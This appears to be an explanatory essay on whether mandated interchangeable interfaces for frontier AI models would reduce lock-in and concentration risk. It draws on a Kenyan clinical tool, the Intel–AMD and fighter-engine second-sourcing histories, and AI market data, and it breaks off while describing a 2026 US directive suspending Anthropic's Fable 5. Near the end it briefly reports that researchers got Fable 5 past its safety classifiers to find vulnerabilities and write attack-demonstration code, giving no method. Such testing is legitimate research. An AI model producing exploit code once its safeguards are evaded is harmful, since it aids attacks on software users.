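# Second-sourcing frontier AI: would mandated interchangeable model interfaces reduce lock-in and concentration risk?

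## What is a second source, and what would one be for an AI model?

A second source is another supplier qualified to deliver a part that can replace the original without redesign. The term comes from electronics, where makers of complex chips often licensed another company to manufacture the same design because customers did not want one factory's troubles to stop their own production. Hospitals, banks and armed forces now build software around AI models that a few companies run on their own computers, which raises the same worry. One remedy would be an interface mandate, a legal or contractual duty on developers to offer their models through a standard interface so that customers could replace one model with another.

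At Penda Health, which runs 16 primary-care clinics in Nairobi, a second source would have to replace the AI model behind a tool called AI Consult. Clinicians type each visit into an electronic record. Whenever they finish an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the record system sends the visit so far to the model, and the tool returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow is a bell the clinician may ignore, and red is a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge before going on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, which in the study used GPT-4o, made by the American company OpenAI. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) recounts the visit of a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted the clinician to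 listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

The tool's average effect is less dramatic. Across 39,849 visits, Korom and colleagues, several of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. A later randomised trial with nearly 10,000 patients found no significant reduction in treatment failures within 14 days. So Penda could keep operating for a day without GPT-4o, though some mistakes the tool now catches would go uncorrected.

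AI models can become unavailable. OpenAI classifies its own as active, deprecated (still usable until an announced date) or shut down. Governments can force a withdrawal with less notice. In June 2026, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to abruptly disable two models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Korom and colleagues call the design of Penda's AI Consult "model-agnostic" and write that any model can easily replace GPT-4o. Whether that is true depends on how much AI Consult relies on GPT-4o itself and how much on the work Penda did around it.

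### How software reaches a model

GPT-4o is a large language model, a program that developers train on enormous quantities of text to produce text in response to input. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, a status it can lose quickly. Penda chose GPT-4o before OpenAI's stronger GPT-4.1 and o3 were available, but both were out by the time the study was published. Most frontier developers keep their models' parameters (the numbers set by training) private. The exceptions are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

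Customers of a closed model therefore use it through a model interface, or API, the documented way a program sends requests to a model and receives its answers. The exact structure of those messages is the wire format. Each request contains a prompt, the text with instructions for the model. Penda's prompt contains the details of the visit, a summary of the relevant clinical guidelines, a definition of each category and worked examples of red, yellow and green answers. Penda asks the model for a colour, a reason and an action to consider.

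Other applications need more than an answer from the model. In a tool call, the model replies with the name of a function, such as a search of a drug database, and the inputs for it. The surrounding software runs the function and sends back the result. An agent is a model that works through many such steps towards a goal with little human direction.

The harness is the prompts, tools and control code that a customer or vendor builds around the model to make it useful. Penda's harness took a lot of work. For example, its engineers found that when a clinician dismissed an old red alert, the system called the model again on notes the clinician was still typing. This caused a cycle of inappropriate pop-ups, and the engineers had to rewrite the rule for when to call the model.

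How easily a customer can change developers depends partly on who holds the harness. Penda keeps its harness in its own record system. Sheba Medical Center in Israel will instead integrate its clinical protocols and policy documents directly into a platform that OpenAI supplies, according to PYMNTS's *Hospitals Follow Banks' Playbook for Taming Generic AI* (2026). This gives a hospital more to move if it changes developer. In the trade magazine LeadDev, one practitioner recommends Goose, an open-source agent, partly because a vendor-neutral harness lets the customer change models after a price rise, a model retirement or a government ban.

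Even a customer who owns the whole harness controls little on the vendor's side of the interface. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), the vendor decides which version a model name such as "GPT-5" currently points to, which submodel a router passes a request to, which tools are active, how many requests a customer may send, and when the model retires.

### Lock-in and concentration risk

People who want second sources for AI usually have two fears, and they tend to voice them together.

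Vendor lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier costs a customer more than staying, even though the supplier has become worse or more expensive. The switching cost is everything the customer must spend, redo or lose to change supplier. If a rival offers the same service for a price *p*, and moving to it costs *s*, the present supplier can charge almost *p* + *s* before the customer gains by leaving. Farrell and Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) gives the standard economic account, in which vendors use introductory offers to compete for customers whom they can later charge more in this way. *Dual Sourcing and Resilient Supply Chains* (2023) gives the example of a gas pipeline, whose supplier has a strong incentive to promise low prices until the buyer has paid for the pipe and to raise them afterwards.

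Sellers do not always want this power. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, showed that when setup costs are large and customers expect to be locked in, a monopolist can earn more by committing in advance to let a competitor in later. When setup costs are small, the monopolist typically does as well without the commitment. If building around a model is expensive, some developers might therefore accept a second source without a law.

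Switching costs in AI include fresh evaluation, changes to core parts of an application, rebuilt engineering workflows and staff training, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025). These costs may also start to build up before developers choose a provider, since coding agents might already have written one provider's services into the program, a possibility raised by *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026).

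The current strength of lock-in is harder to establish. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) gives lock-in as the reason closed models take about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open ones are often cheaper and increasingly comparable. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. Between May and September 2025, closed models there cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (words or pieces of words), against $0.23 for open ones, while open models reached about 90% of closed-model performance. The paper treats the premium as payment for reliability, integration and avoiding migration costs. But changing models on OpenRouter takes relatively little technical effort, so incompatible message formats are probably not the main reason its customers pay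 more, and some may simply want the extra performance.

Concentration risk is the danger that one supplier's failure harms many users at once, or one user severely. The European Union's legal definition for financial firms, in *Article 3, Definitions, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, covers both cases. It counts a dependency as a concentration risk if the provider's failure could endanger one firm's critical functions or the financial stability of the Union. The danger is greatest for a critical deployment, one whose interruption or error would seriously harm public safety, defence, health, finance or essential services. The European Union's *Criteria for designating critical service providers* (2024) apply a similar test in finance, based on whether disruption would materially impair a firm's financial performance or the soundness or continuity of its services. By a test of this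 kind, AI Consult is a borderline case because the clinics would go on treating patients without it. An AI system that a hospital had no staff to replace would clearly be critical.

A second source that reduces lock-in may not reduce concentration risk, because buyers can tolerate different delays and prices in each case. If OpenAI tripled its price, Penda would need a credible threat to leave. A rival model that its engineers could get working in six months would be enough, because the extra cost would build up gradually. If GPT-4o suddenly stopped working, that rival would be nearly useless. Penda would then be glad to have an immediate backup even at five times the price, though a backup that expensive would not have helped it bargain with OpenAI.

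A choice of suppliers also does not guarantee that they fail separately. *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that firms with several AI providers can still suffer simultaneous failures, because apparently independent systems often share infrastructure, data and decision-making characteristics. Easier switching might even make things worse, because if every bank could move to the best model within a day, most of them might end up on the same one.

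Schoemaker's case for mandated interoperability depends on how quickly customers can switch systems. In *The Off-Switch Problem*, written after the June 2026 directive, Schoemaker argues that substitutability turns a foreign kill switch into "an inconvenience", and that governments must require it through procurement rules, competition policy and contract terms because incumbents have every incentive to make leaving costly. This assumes that an application built on one system can run on another without being rebuilt. If it can, a mandate helps with interruption as well as price. If only the message format is interchangeable, a mandate may still lower switching costs but leave a hospital exposed on the day its access is cut off.

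### Three things "second source" could mean

Some of the disagreement about second sources for AI comes from the phrase itself, which can refer to quite different arrangements.

One kind of second source for an AI model is a second host, meaning another company that runs the same model. This is the nearest equivalent to most hardware second-sourcing. A US defence procurement clause, *Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), defines an authorised aftermarket manufacturer as an organisation that makes a part with the original maker's authority and from the original maker's designs. Open-weight models are well suited to second hosting because any host can download the parameters. Some closed models are also available from more than one cloud.

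The copy is less exact than it sounds. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) defines what a customer of a hosted model really consumes as

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

where v is the model variant, p the provider, π the protocol, W the rule for how much text the model can take in, C the price schedule, L the speed, R the reliability and t the moment of measurement. Two hosts of "the same model" have v in common and may differ in everything else. Hosts also make different choices about quantization, which stores the parameters at lower precision to save computing power, so even v may cover slightly different things. A second host protects against one company's outage or price rise. It is no help if a government bans the model or the model itself has a dangerous flaw.

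Another arrangement, and the one an interface mandate delivers, is a same-interface model, which comes from a different developer but accepts the same requests. Electronics has something similar in the pin-compatible part, which Applied EE's *Second-Source Strategies* describes as a part from another manufacturer with the same package, the same pinout and specifications similar enough for it to drop into the circuit. The comparison makes AI models seem easier to substitute than they are, because an engineer can check a chip's voltages and timings against a specification sheet, but no such sheet covers how a language model will judge a patient's notes.

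The loosest meaning is a reworked replacement, a different model that can do the job once engineers have rewritten prompts, adapted tools and tested the result. This falls outside the strict definition of a second source, which rules out redesign, but it still has value if the buyer prepares it early. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* uses the term "option value" for what a buyer gains by being able to turn to a new supplier later. For a critical deployment, most of that value depends on doing the rework before an interruption.

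### Four levels of interchangeability

How well one model can replace another depends on what has to match. For cloud computing, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Cloud computing — Interoperability and portability* (2017) distinguishes transport, syntactic, semantic, behavioural and policy interoperability. A simpler division into four levels is enough for AI models.

| Level | What must match | Open question |
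|---|---|---|
| Message format | The structure of requests and answers | How far do interfaces already agree, and what would a mandate add? |
| Features | What the service can do: tool calls, length of input, speed, enforced answer formats | Which features could a common standard cover, and what happens to those only one developer offers? |
| Behaviour | The answers themselves, closely enough for the job | How much do they change when the model changes and the interface does not? |
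| Approval for use | Permission to rely on the model | Who must test a replacement, and can they finish before the original is gone? |

Message format is the easiest level for Penda. A developer could rewrite the request, or Penda could use a gateway, which is software that accepts requests in one format and passes them to models from several providers.

Features would take more thought. Penda passed over slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, because feedback comes too late if the clinician has already explained the plan to the patient. A slow replacement would fail here even if its medical judgement were excellent. Features can also disappear while the models stay. In June 2026, OpenAI announced on its *Deprecations* page that Agent Builder, one of its tools for making agents, would shut down on 30 November.

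The term "model-agnostic" looks optimistic when applied to behaviour. Penda found in live testing that the usefulness of AI Consult depended heavily on the model's thresholds for red, yellow and green, which Penda set by adjusting the prompt and observing GPT-4o's responses. Missing vital signs had to trigger red. Gaps in the patient's history at first triggered red too often, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. Another model given the same prompt could apply different thresholds, and clinicians who see too many alerts may begin to ignore them. Ordinary software has the same problem on a smaller scale. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites earlier research in which changes in a service's behaviour carried through to the programs that used it, even though the interface had stayed the same.

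Approval for use is separate from the software. Korom and colleagues ran their study with the approval of Kenya's Ministry of Health, its Digital Health Agency, Nairobi County and an ethics committee. Such approval rests on evidence about a particular system, and Penda's evidence is about GPT-4o. Someone would have to decide how much of it applies to another model and which tests to repeat. This work is called requalification, which means testing and approving a replacement model for a use before anyone may rely on it.

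## How did second-sourcing work for chips and jet engines?

In the 1970s, a computer maker that bought a chip from a second source often had to do little requalification, because the second source had made the chip using the first company's tooling. The practice of demanding a second source came from the US armed forces. Jack Carsten, who entered the business in 1965, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Sole Source Decision Oral History Panel* (2008) that almost all chip sales then were military and that several firms commonly bid to supply the same circuit. Early chips were unreliable and demand was hard to forecast, so a second factory protected buyers against bad batches and shortages. Computer makers copied the practice, and their purchasing departments often rejected designs that relied on a chip with only one maker.

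According to Carsten, sellers found an easy way to comply with second-sourcing requirements. They persuaded a rival to issue a data sheet (the document that lists a part's specifications) for their chip, then made sure the rival never shipped any. Sellers wanted "as many paper sources as you could find."

### IBM, Intel and AMD

Intel launched the 8086, the first x86 processor, in 1978 and soon arranged for Mostek, Siemens and Fujitsu to be second sources. Mostek dropped the chip in late 1980 to make a rival Motorola processor, complaining that Intel had never really helped. Siemens and Fujitsu could not build the 8086 even with help. Intel therefore had no working second source while IBM was designing its first personal computer around the 8088, a variant of the 8086.

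The former Intel executives on the museum's panel disagree about when IBM objected. Carsten says IBM's purchasing department would not let the PC into production until Intel found an American company that could actually ship the chip, and that IBM had a competing design with the Motorola processor to fall back on. Dave House, who later ran Intel's microprocessor business, remembers that a renegade group in Florida designed the PC outside the purchasing department's control, and that the pressure came after the machine started selling. The dates fit House's account better, since IBM announced the PC in August 1981 and Intel signed with its new second source in February 1982. If he is right, IBM was already tied to Intel when it began to insist on a second source, and Intel still agreed, presumably because IBM had become such a large customer.

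The new second source was Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a smaller company that had built much of its business on making other firms' chips. AMD felt that Intel had treated it badly in an earlier deal, and signing meant abandoning an alliance with another processor company, Zilog, so it wanted rights to future chips as well as the 8086. The Supreme Court of California's *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (1994) sets out the terms. For ten years, each company could offer its chips to the other. A company that accepted a chip would get the technical information and licences to make it and would pay a royalty, and the chip's developer would earn the right to make one of the other company's chips. A formula calculated each chip's value from its size and complexity. Electronic Design's *A Conversation With Judge J. Barton Phelps* likens this system to frequent-flyer miles. AMD could pay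 cash for the 8086 itself.

The 1982 contract between Intel and AMD was mainly a technology transfer, in which the original maker hands over its design, sometimes on a magnetic tape from which the newcomer can produce masks, the stencils that print a circuit onto silicon. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law Following "ICE" Module of Trial* (1994) distinguishes this from reverse engineering, in which the newcomer takes the original chip apart and designs an equivalent with little or no help, which often takes considerable time. The appeal ruling in FindLaw's *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corporation* describes a "how-to-kit" of manufacturing data, with licences at a 3% royalty. AMD needed the licences as much as the design. Tom Dunlap, formerly Intel's general counsel, said on the panel that making a chip in the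 early 1980s might take 100 or even 1,000 patents.

The federal court found that a second source's chip is compatible if it meets the data-sheet specifications, so AMD's chips did not have to be identical to Intel's, and Intel could withhold features outside those specifications. Intel had recently developed in-circuit emulation, which lets engineers watch a processor's internal state while they debug a product. A 1984 amendment allowed AMD to include the emulation circuitry in its chips but not to connect it to the pins, so customers could not use it. Computer makers could buy the processor from either company, but engineers who wanted the emulation feature could get it only from Intel.

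### Why Intel kept the 386

The arrangement broke down when Intel stopped needing it. By 1984 AMD had produced nothing that Intel wanted, so Intel gave AMD the next two processors, the 186 and 286, on what Dunlap called a loan of points, and charged higher royalties until AMD repaid it. In October 1985 Intel launched the 386, its first 32-bit x86 processor. House had never understood why a company would win a market and then give the design to its competitors. He decided not to transfer the 386, and Andy Grove, later Intel's chief executive, backed him over Carsten's objections.

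Intel had a respectable reason for turning down AMD's products, which its engineers thought were too poor to put into production even if they were free. The formula contributed to the problem by rewarding AMD for large, complicated chips and, Carsten thought, by giving Intel no way to approve the specifications. The arbitrator who later heard the dispute agreed that Intel had no duty to accept the products.

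But Intel had also decided in mid-1984 to take no more AMD products, regardless of quality, and it hid the decision. An internal memo from that October laid out a plan to assure AMD that it was still Intel's primary source while accepting no more of its products. Slater (1992), in *AMD Awarded 386 Rights, $15 Million Damages*, quotes another note as saying "Best for Intel is no second source". Its writer also warned that a public sole-source strategy would limit the market for the 386. AMD believed for about two years that the agreement had a future, and Slater points out that Intel's customers did too.

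This time IBM did not insist on a second supplier. In 1983 it had won the right to make Intel processors for its own computers, as long as it also bought a set share from Intel. It was now designing its own faster version of the 286 and had no plans to use the 386. Intel offered customers two of its own factories as a substitute for a second company. This protected buyers against a fire or a bad production run, but Intel still set the price.

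AMD went to court to compel arbitration in April 1987. The hearings took 355 days over four and a half years. The arbitrator, a retired judge, Barton Phelps, found that Intel had breached its duty of good faith. He also blamed AMD for putting off its own design after it had inferred, by mid-1985, that it would not get the 386. AMD had asked for $2.2 billion. For the 386, Phelps awarded it one dollar and a royalty-free licence to any Intel technology in the version that AMD had by then reverse-engineered. Slater reports that AMD received $15 million for other breaches, while Intel kept $23 million in royalties that AMD had paid under protest. An appeal court struck out the licence, but California's Supreme Court restored it in December 1994.

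AMD did not produce its own 386 until March 1991, more than five years after Intel launched the original. This suggests that a contractual duty may not protect buyers from a sudden loss of supply, since a ruling in 1992 did not help a computer maker that needed another source of 386s in 1987.

x86 buyers did get a competing supplier in the end, though of a looser kind. In a case against the Japanese company NEC, Intel established that copyright protects microcode, the small programs inside a processor that carry out its instructions. NEC itself escaped liability because it had changed the code enough, but other imitators now had to get a licence or write their own. Rewritten microcode changes the timing of signals at a chip's pins. By 2008, House said, AMD's processors ran the same software as Intel's but no longer fitted the same circuit boards. A PC maker that changed supplier had to design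 a new board, while the software could stay as it was. This is probably the part of the story closest to an interface mandate for AI, because two independent designs competed behind a shared instruction set. An instruction set pins down what the processor must compute, however, and a wire format settles only the shape of the messages.

### The Great Engine War

The US Air Force instead got a second source for fighter engines by paying a competitor to develop a different engine for the same job.

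Pratt & Whitney won the contract for the F100, the engine of the F-15 fighter, and the Navy planned to buy a version too. When the Navy cancelled, the Air Force had to renegotiate what was now a sole-source contract, and the cost rose by $522 million, according to *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* (2025). To make up for the lost orders, the Air Force also chose a variant of the F100 for its F-16, which made it even more dependent on Pratt & Whitney. The engine entered service in 1974 and soon suffered stalls that forced pilots to shut it down and restart it in flight. It also wore out so quickly that maintenance costs rose sharply.

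General Electric had lost the F100 competition and, with it, a decade of fighter-engine work. The Air Force persuaded Congress to appropriate $82.5 million for a General Electric engine and moved another $33 million from a Navy programme. According to *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*, the spending was meant to make Pratt & Whitney more responsive and to have a demonstrated alternative on standby. General Electric adapted the B-1 bomber's engine into the F110 rather than copying the F100, and sold the F110 on reliability and simplicity.

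In 1983 the Air Force asked Pratt & Whitney and GE for proposals and said it would consider "dual awards". In February 1984 it split its fighter-engine purchase between them, according to Aero Corner's *The Air Force Wants Someone Other Than Pratt & Whitney and GE*. By then Pratt & Whitney had an improved F100 to offer. In *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, a study for the RAND research institute, Camm and Glennan (1993) call both development programmes exceptionally successful and give low technological risk as one reason. Each company changed selected parts of an engine it already had.

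The Air Force mainly wanted reliability and got it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an “Engine War”*, which says only that the competition may have lowered the price. Aero Corner reports that the Air Force credited the competition with roughly $2 billion in savings, but that figure depends on what Pratt & Whitney would have charged without a rival, which nobody observed. Colonel Robert Drewes, who wrote a book about the episode, thought the Department of Defense deserved praise for it. Buyers of the improved F100 also benefited from General Electric's presence, since the threat of losing orders gave Pratt & Whitney a reason to fix its engine.

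Congress wanted to repeat this with the F-35. In 1996 it ordered an alternate engine, the F136, from General Electric and Rolls-Royce. The F136 and Pratt & Whitney's engine would differ in design but be interchangeable in the aircraft. Pratt & Whitney opposed the plan and had a three-year head start. In 2011 the Pentagon cancelled the F136 to save the remaining development money, which left the F-35 with one engine supplier. StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2021) argues that the resulting lack of competition cost billions. This may be right, but the article is an opinion piece, and it is hard to know how much the F136 would have saved, just as it is hard to know what the F100 would have cost without a rival.

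The Air Force does not seem satisfied even where two suppliers remain. In 2026 it asked industry, without committing any money, whether a third company could supply engines for the F-15EX and F-16. MiGFlug's *A New Engine War for the F-15EX and F-16* interprets the request as a sign that the Air Force no longer wants to be "a captive customer", and gives a demand forecast of 180 engines a year by 2034.

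### Why a seller might want a competitor

House's question of why a company would hand a winning design to its rivals has a good economic answer, which Farrell and Gallini gave for sellers whose customers face large setup costs. These customers can see a price rise coming, and a promise of low prices alone does not reassure them.

An example with invented figures shows why a competitor helps. A computer maker would pay up to $60 for a chip this year and $60 for another next year. Each chip costs $10 to make, and redesigning the computer around it costs $70. After the redesign, a sole supplier can charge the full $60 next year, leaving the computer maker no gain that year. The computer maker would therefore lose $10 by adopting the chip, even if this year's chip were free. The supplier would have to pay the customer to adopt it, and a customer might take the money and never build the computer.

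Now suppose the supplier has already licensed a competitor, so next year's price will fall to about $10. The computer maker expects to gain $50 next year and will pay up to 60 − 70 + 50 = $40 now. The supplier earns $30 this year instead of making no sale. If the redesign cost only $50, the supplier could earn $50 with or without the license. Without it, the supplier would sell the first chip at cost and the next one at $60. With it, the supplier would charge $60 this year and face competition next year. In this example, licensing a competitor therefore raises the supplier's profit only when the redesign is expensive.

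Shepard (1987), in *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*, modelled a market where buyers care about both price and quality, but contracts can fix only the price. A monopolist's promise of good quality is not credible there. If it licenses rivals, the firms must compete on quality, so buyers trust the product more and demand rises. Licensing can then be profitable even if it raises the industry's costs. Shepard's model fits the F100 better than Farrell and Gallini's, since the Air Force's main complaint was that the engine stalled and wore out.

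In both models, buyers expect competition because the seller has actually committed to it. Intel made that commitment with the 8086, since AMD held the design and the licences and Intel could not easily take them back. With the 386, buyers had only an expectation, which Intel encouraged while avoiding the cost of a real second source. Farrell and Klemperer list second-sourcing among the ways a seller can influence what buyers expect, and the Intel memos show that the expectation can benefit the seller even when it is false. A buyer should therefore not count on a second source until that company holds everything it needs to deliver.

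### What a second producer costs

Maintaining two producers usually costs a buyer more than maintaining one. In aircraft and weapons production, unit costs fall as workers and engineers gain experience, a pattern known as the learning or experience curve. Splitting an order leaves each producer with less experience.

Anton and Yao (1987), in *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve*, model a government buying a weapon. One company develops the weapon and makes the first units under contract, then a second source bids against it to make the rest. Because the government does not know the developer's costs, the developer can overstate them. The auction limits this, as does the government's option to buy a different, more expensive system. Under the contracts that cost the government least, the developer has reason to reveal its true costs, and the government can credibly threaten to stop production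 if they are high.

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that an air force needs 800 engines. A company's first 100 engines cost an average of $10 million each, and the average over all the engines it has built falls by 10% whenever its total output doubles. A single company doubles its output three times between 100 and 800, so its average cost falls to 10 × 0.9³ = $7.29 million and the whole order costs $5,832 million. Two companies that make 400 each get two doublings, for an average of $8.10 million and a combined cost of $6,480 million. Splitting the order therefore adds $648 million because each company learns less from production. Tooling and qualification for the second company might add another $200 million.

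But the buyer also pays the suppliers' margins, which competition affects. If rivalry keeps each company's margin at 5% of cost, the split order costs the buyer 6,480 × 1.05 + 200 = $7,004 million. A sole supplier would have to charge a margin of just over 20% to match that.

| Engines needed | Fall in average cost per doubling | Cost with one producer | Cost with two producers | Sole supplier's margin above which two are cheaper |
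|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 10% | $5,832m | $6,480m | 20% |
| 800 | 20% | $4,096m | $5,120m | 36% |
| 200 | 10% | $1,800m | $2,000m | 28% |

With faster learning, or a smaller order to spread the $200 million over, a second producer pays only against a greedier monopolist.

The example favors competition by assuming that the two rivals will compete. If each is sure of a share, neither loses much by bidding high. Lyon's *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* cites theory that split awards create strong incentives to collude unless the bidders are unsure of each other's costs, as they may be early in the production of a sophisticated weapon. But from the early 1980s, Pentagon policy encouraged production competition particularly for simpler technologies, where rivals can guess each other's costs more easily and so, on this theory, have more incentive to collude.

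*Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* points out that an incumbent who expects a competitor later also expects less profit, which affects its decisions before any rival appears. The option to switch suppliers therefore has a downside for the buyer even if the buyer never uses it. However, *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* finds that in a two-period model with learning and entry costs, splitting the order can lower the expected total cost in some cases, because it keeps a rival in the next competition who would otherwise be absent.

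### Did dual-sourcing save the Pentagon money?

The evidence from real programmes is mixed, and most of it dates from the 1980s. *The effects of competition on defense contractor pricing behavior* (1988) examined pricing data for five subsystems of the Sidewinder air-to-air missile, each with two producers. The original producer cut its prices more after the second arrived, and the second immediately matched those prices. The learning curve suggests that the second producer's inexperience should have made its prices higher, but it did not, although a newcomer may accept a loss to win a place.

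In a 1989 study for the Navy, Beltramo found that in five of six programmes, the first competitive batch was cheaper but prices then fell more slowly than he would have expected from a sole supplier. This is roughly what lost learning would produce. Whether the early discount outweighs the slower decline depends on how many units the buyer still needs. Only the sixth programme showed the pattern that supporters of competition expected, in which prices drop when the rival enters and then fall faster. The Pentagon's acquisition college distributed a cost model based on that pattern.

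Industry slumps can also distort before-and-after comparisons. Greer and Liao (1984), in *Cost Analysis for Competitive Major Weapon Systems Procurement*, found that the share of the aerospace industry's capacity in use was a major determinant of weapon prices. Companies have more reason to bid low when their factories are idle, so if the Pentagon brought in a second producer during a slump, an analyst could easily credit the competition with a discount that the slump caused.

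Second sources also serve purposes other than saving money. CSBA's *The Effects of Competition on Defense Acquisitions* (2012), a framework for deciding when dual-sourcing cuts costs, deliberately leaves out innovation and operational risk. The Air Force cared most about getting an engine that did not stall, and a hospital that wants an emergency backup for its AI model is in a similar position. The price studies are more relevant to people who support an interface mandate because it would make AI cheaper, and they provide only modest support for that argument.

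### What made it work

The chip and engine cases have several conditions in common, and the failures show what happens when one is missing.

Buyers had a fixed written specification, the data sheet, and AMD's chip counted as a replacement because it did what the sheet listed. Buyers could also see from the sheet where their protection ended, as with Intel's emulation circuitry. The Pentagon's modular open systems rule applies the same idea to the interfaces between a weapon's parts. It is much less clear whether anyone can write such a specification for a language model's behaviour.

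The second producer also needed a design. AMD got the 8086 quickly because Intel transferred the tape and the licences, but it spent years on the 386 because Intel did not transfer them. Even a transfer can fail, as Siemens and Fujitsu found. The engine war shows that a buyer can do without a transfer if a capable rival already has a similar design. General Electric had the B-1's engine, but it still needed more than $115 million of public money to develop it further for fighters. AI developers are more like General Electric than AMD, since several already have capable models and none is likely to give its parameters to a competitor.

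Someone had to test the replacement against the specification, which was manageable for simple chips but became harder as processors grew more complicated. House recalled that the microcode added in each generation made it extremely difficult for a rival to prove its chip was compatible, and much easier for Intel to prove it wasn't. The newcomer had to prove compatibility, and one unexplained incompatibility could put a customer off. Acceptance tests work best when the buyer or a neutral body owns them, because the original supplier has no interest in a rival passing.

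Demand had to be large enough for two producers. The PC market grew quickly enough to support both Intel and AMD, and the Air Force had hundreds of F-16s to equip. The Air Force had already seen the price of the F100 rise when the Navy withdrew and order volume fell. A hospital's order for AI is small, but AI developers spread their costs over millions of other customers, so volume is probably less of an obstacle for general-purpose models than for fighter engines. It could be an obstacle for a specialised model that only a few agencies need.

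Finally, the buyer had to be strong enough to demand a second source and keep demanding it. Intel recruited AMD because IBM required a second source. Once IBM was focused on its own 286, Intel could reassure customers by offering two factories and keeping quiet about its plans for a second source. The Air Force could create a competitor because it controlled the orders and could get money from Congress. When the Pentagon stopped paying for the F136, the F-35 lost its second engine. Most hospitals and banks have nothing like this power over an AI developer. Supporters of a mandate can fairly argue that this is why one is needed, since a law could impose the requirement on behalf of buyers too small to do so themselves.

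## How can a critical user lose access to its model?

Businesses that pay for AI models mostly pay Anthropic, OpenAI or both. The payments company Ramp (2026) tracks AI spending through the card and bill payments of more than 85,000 American firms. In September 2026, 55.9% of these firms paid for some AI product, 43.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Only 4.1% paid xAI, and 0.2% paid the French developer Mistral.

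Spending is even more concentrated. Among the firms that use a Ramp product to track their token spending, 60.5% of the money went to Anthropic in the week to 23 October, 35.1% to OpenAI, 2.2% to xAI and 1.9% to Google. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. The total here is about 4,900, compared with 5,000 for a market split evenly between two companies. Ramp warns that this smaller group does not represent all the AI spending it handles, though the results are similar in direction. The data also cover only American customers of one payments company.

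The shares can move quickly. Four weeks earlier, Anthropic had 51.3% and OpenAI 44.2%. OpenAI's average price per token fell by 42% over the same weeks, while its share of tokens fell by only three points, so most of the change probably came from cheaper OpenAI tokens rather than from customers leaving. The change is therefore weak evidence against lock-in.

Several widely quoted older figures come from investors. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that owns part of Anthropic, reported that Anthropic held 40% of the enterprise market by spending in 2025, against 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. Menlo's figures from earlier that year were 32%, 25% and 20%, but they measured use in working products, so the two sets do not show a trend. A survey by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, gave OpenAI about 56% of spending. Each investor's figures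 put its own company first. Payment records are better evidence because nobody has to remember or estimate what a firm spent.

Anthropic is also ahead in revenue. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*), and it took in another $17.0 billion in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) at $65 billion in July and OpenAI's at just over $40 billion in August. OpenAI's total includes many consumer subscriptions to ChatGPT, so the gap in business sales is probably wider.

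Chinese open-weight models had grown to more than half of usage on the OpenRouter marketplace by mid-2026, according to Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. But OpenRouter's customers have already taken steps to make switching easy, and usage is measured in tokens, so cheap tokens count as much as expensive ones. Among firms that pay for AI on Ramp, at most 6.4% use open models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), which derives this limit from payments to routing platforms.

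Many firms already buy from more than one developer. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier. The overlap has grown since. If 43.8% of firms pay Anthropic and 40.6% pay OpenAI, but only 55.9% pay for any AI, then at least 43.8 + 40.6 − 55.9 = 28.5% pay both, which is about half of the firms that pay for AI. Kharazian offered two explanations. Different teams may prefer different models, or firms may be trying a second vendor before they settle on one. So far the growth fits the first explanation better.

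A firm can pay two developers and still lack a second source. If a hospital's programmers use Anthropic's Claude models and its billing office uses OpenAI's GPT models, the hospital has no tested replacement for either.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

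Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that demonstrated an attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The US government nevertheless judged the finding a threat to national security. On Friday 12 June, it sent Anthropic a directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a second model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

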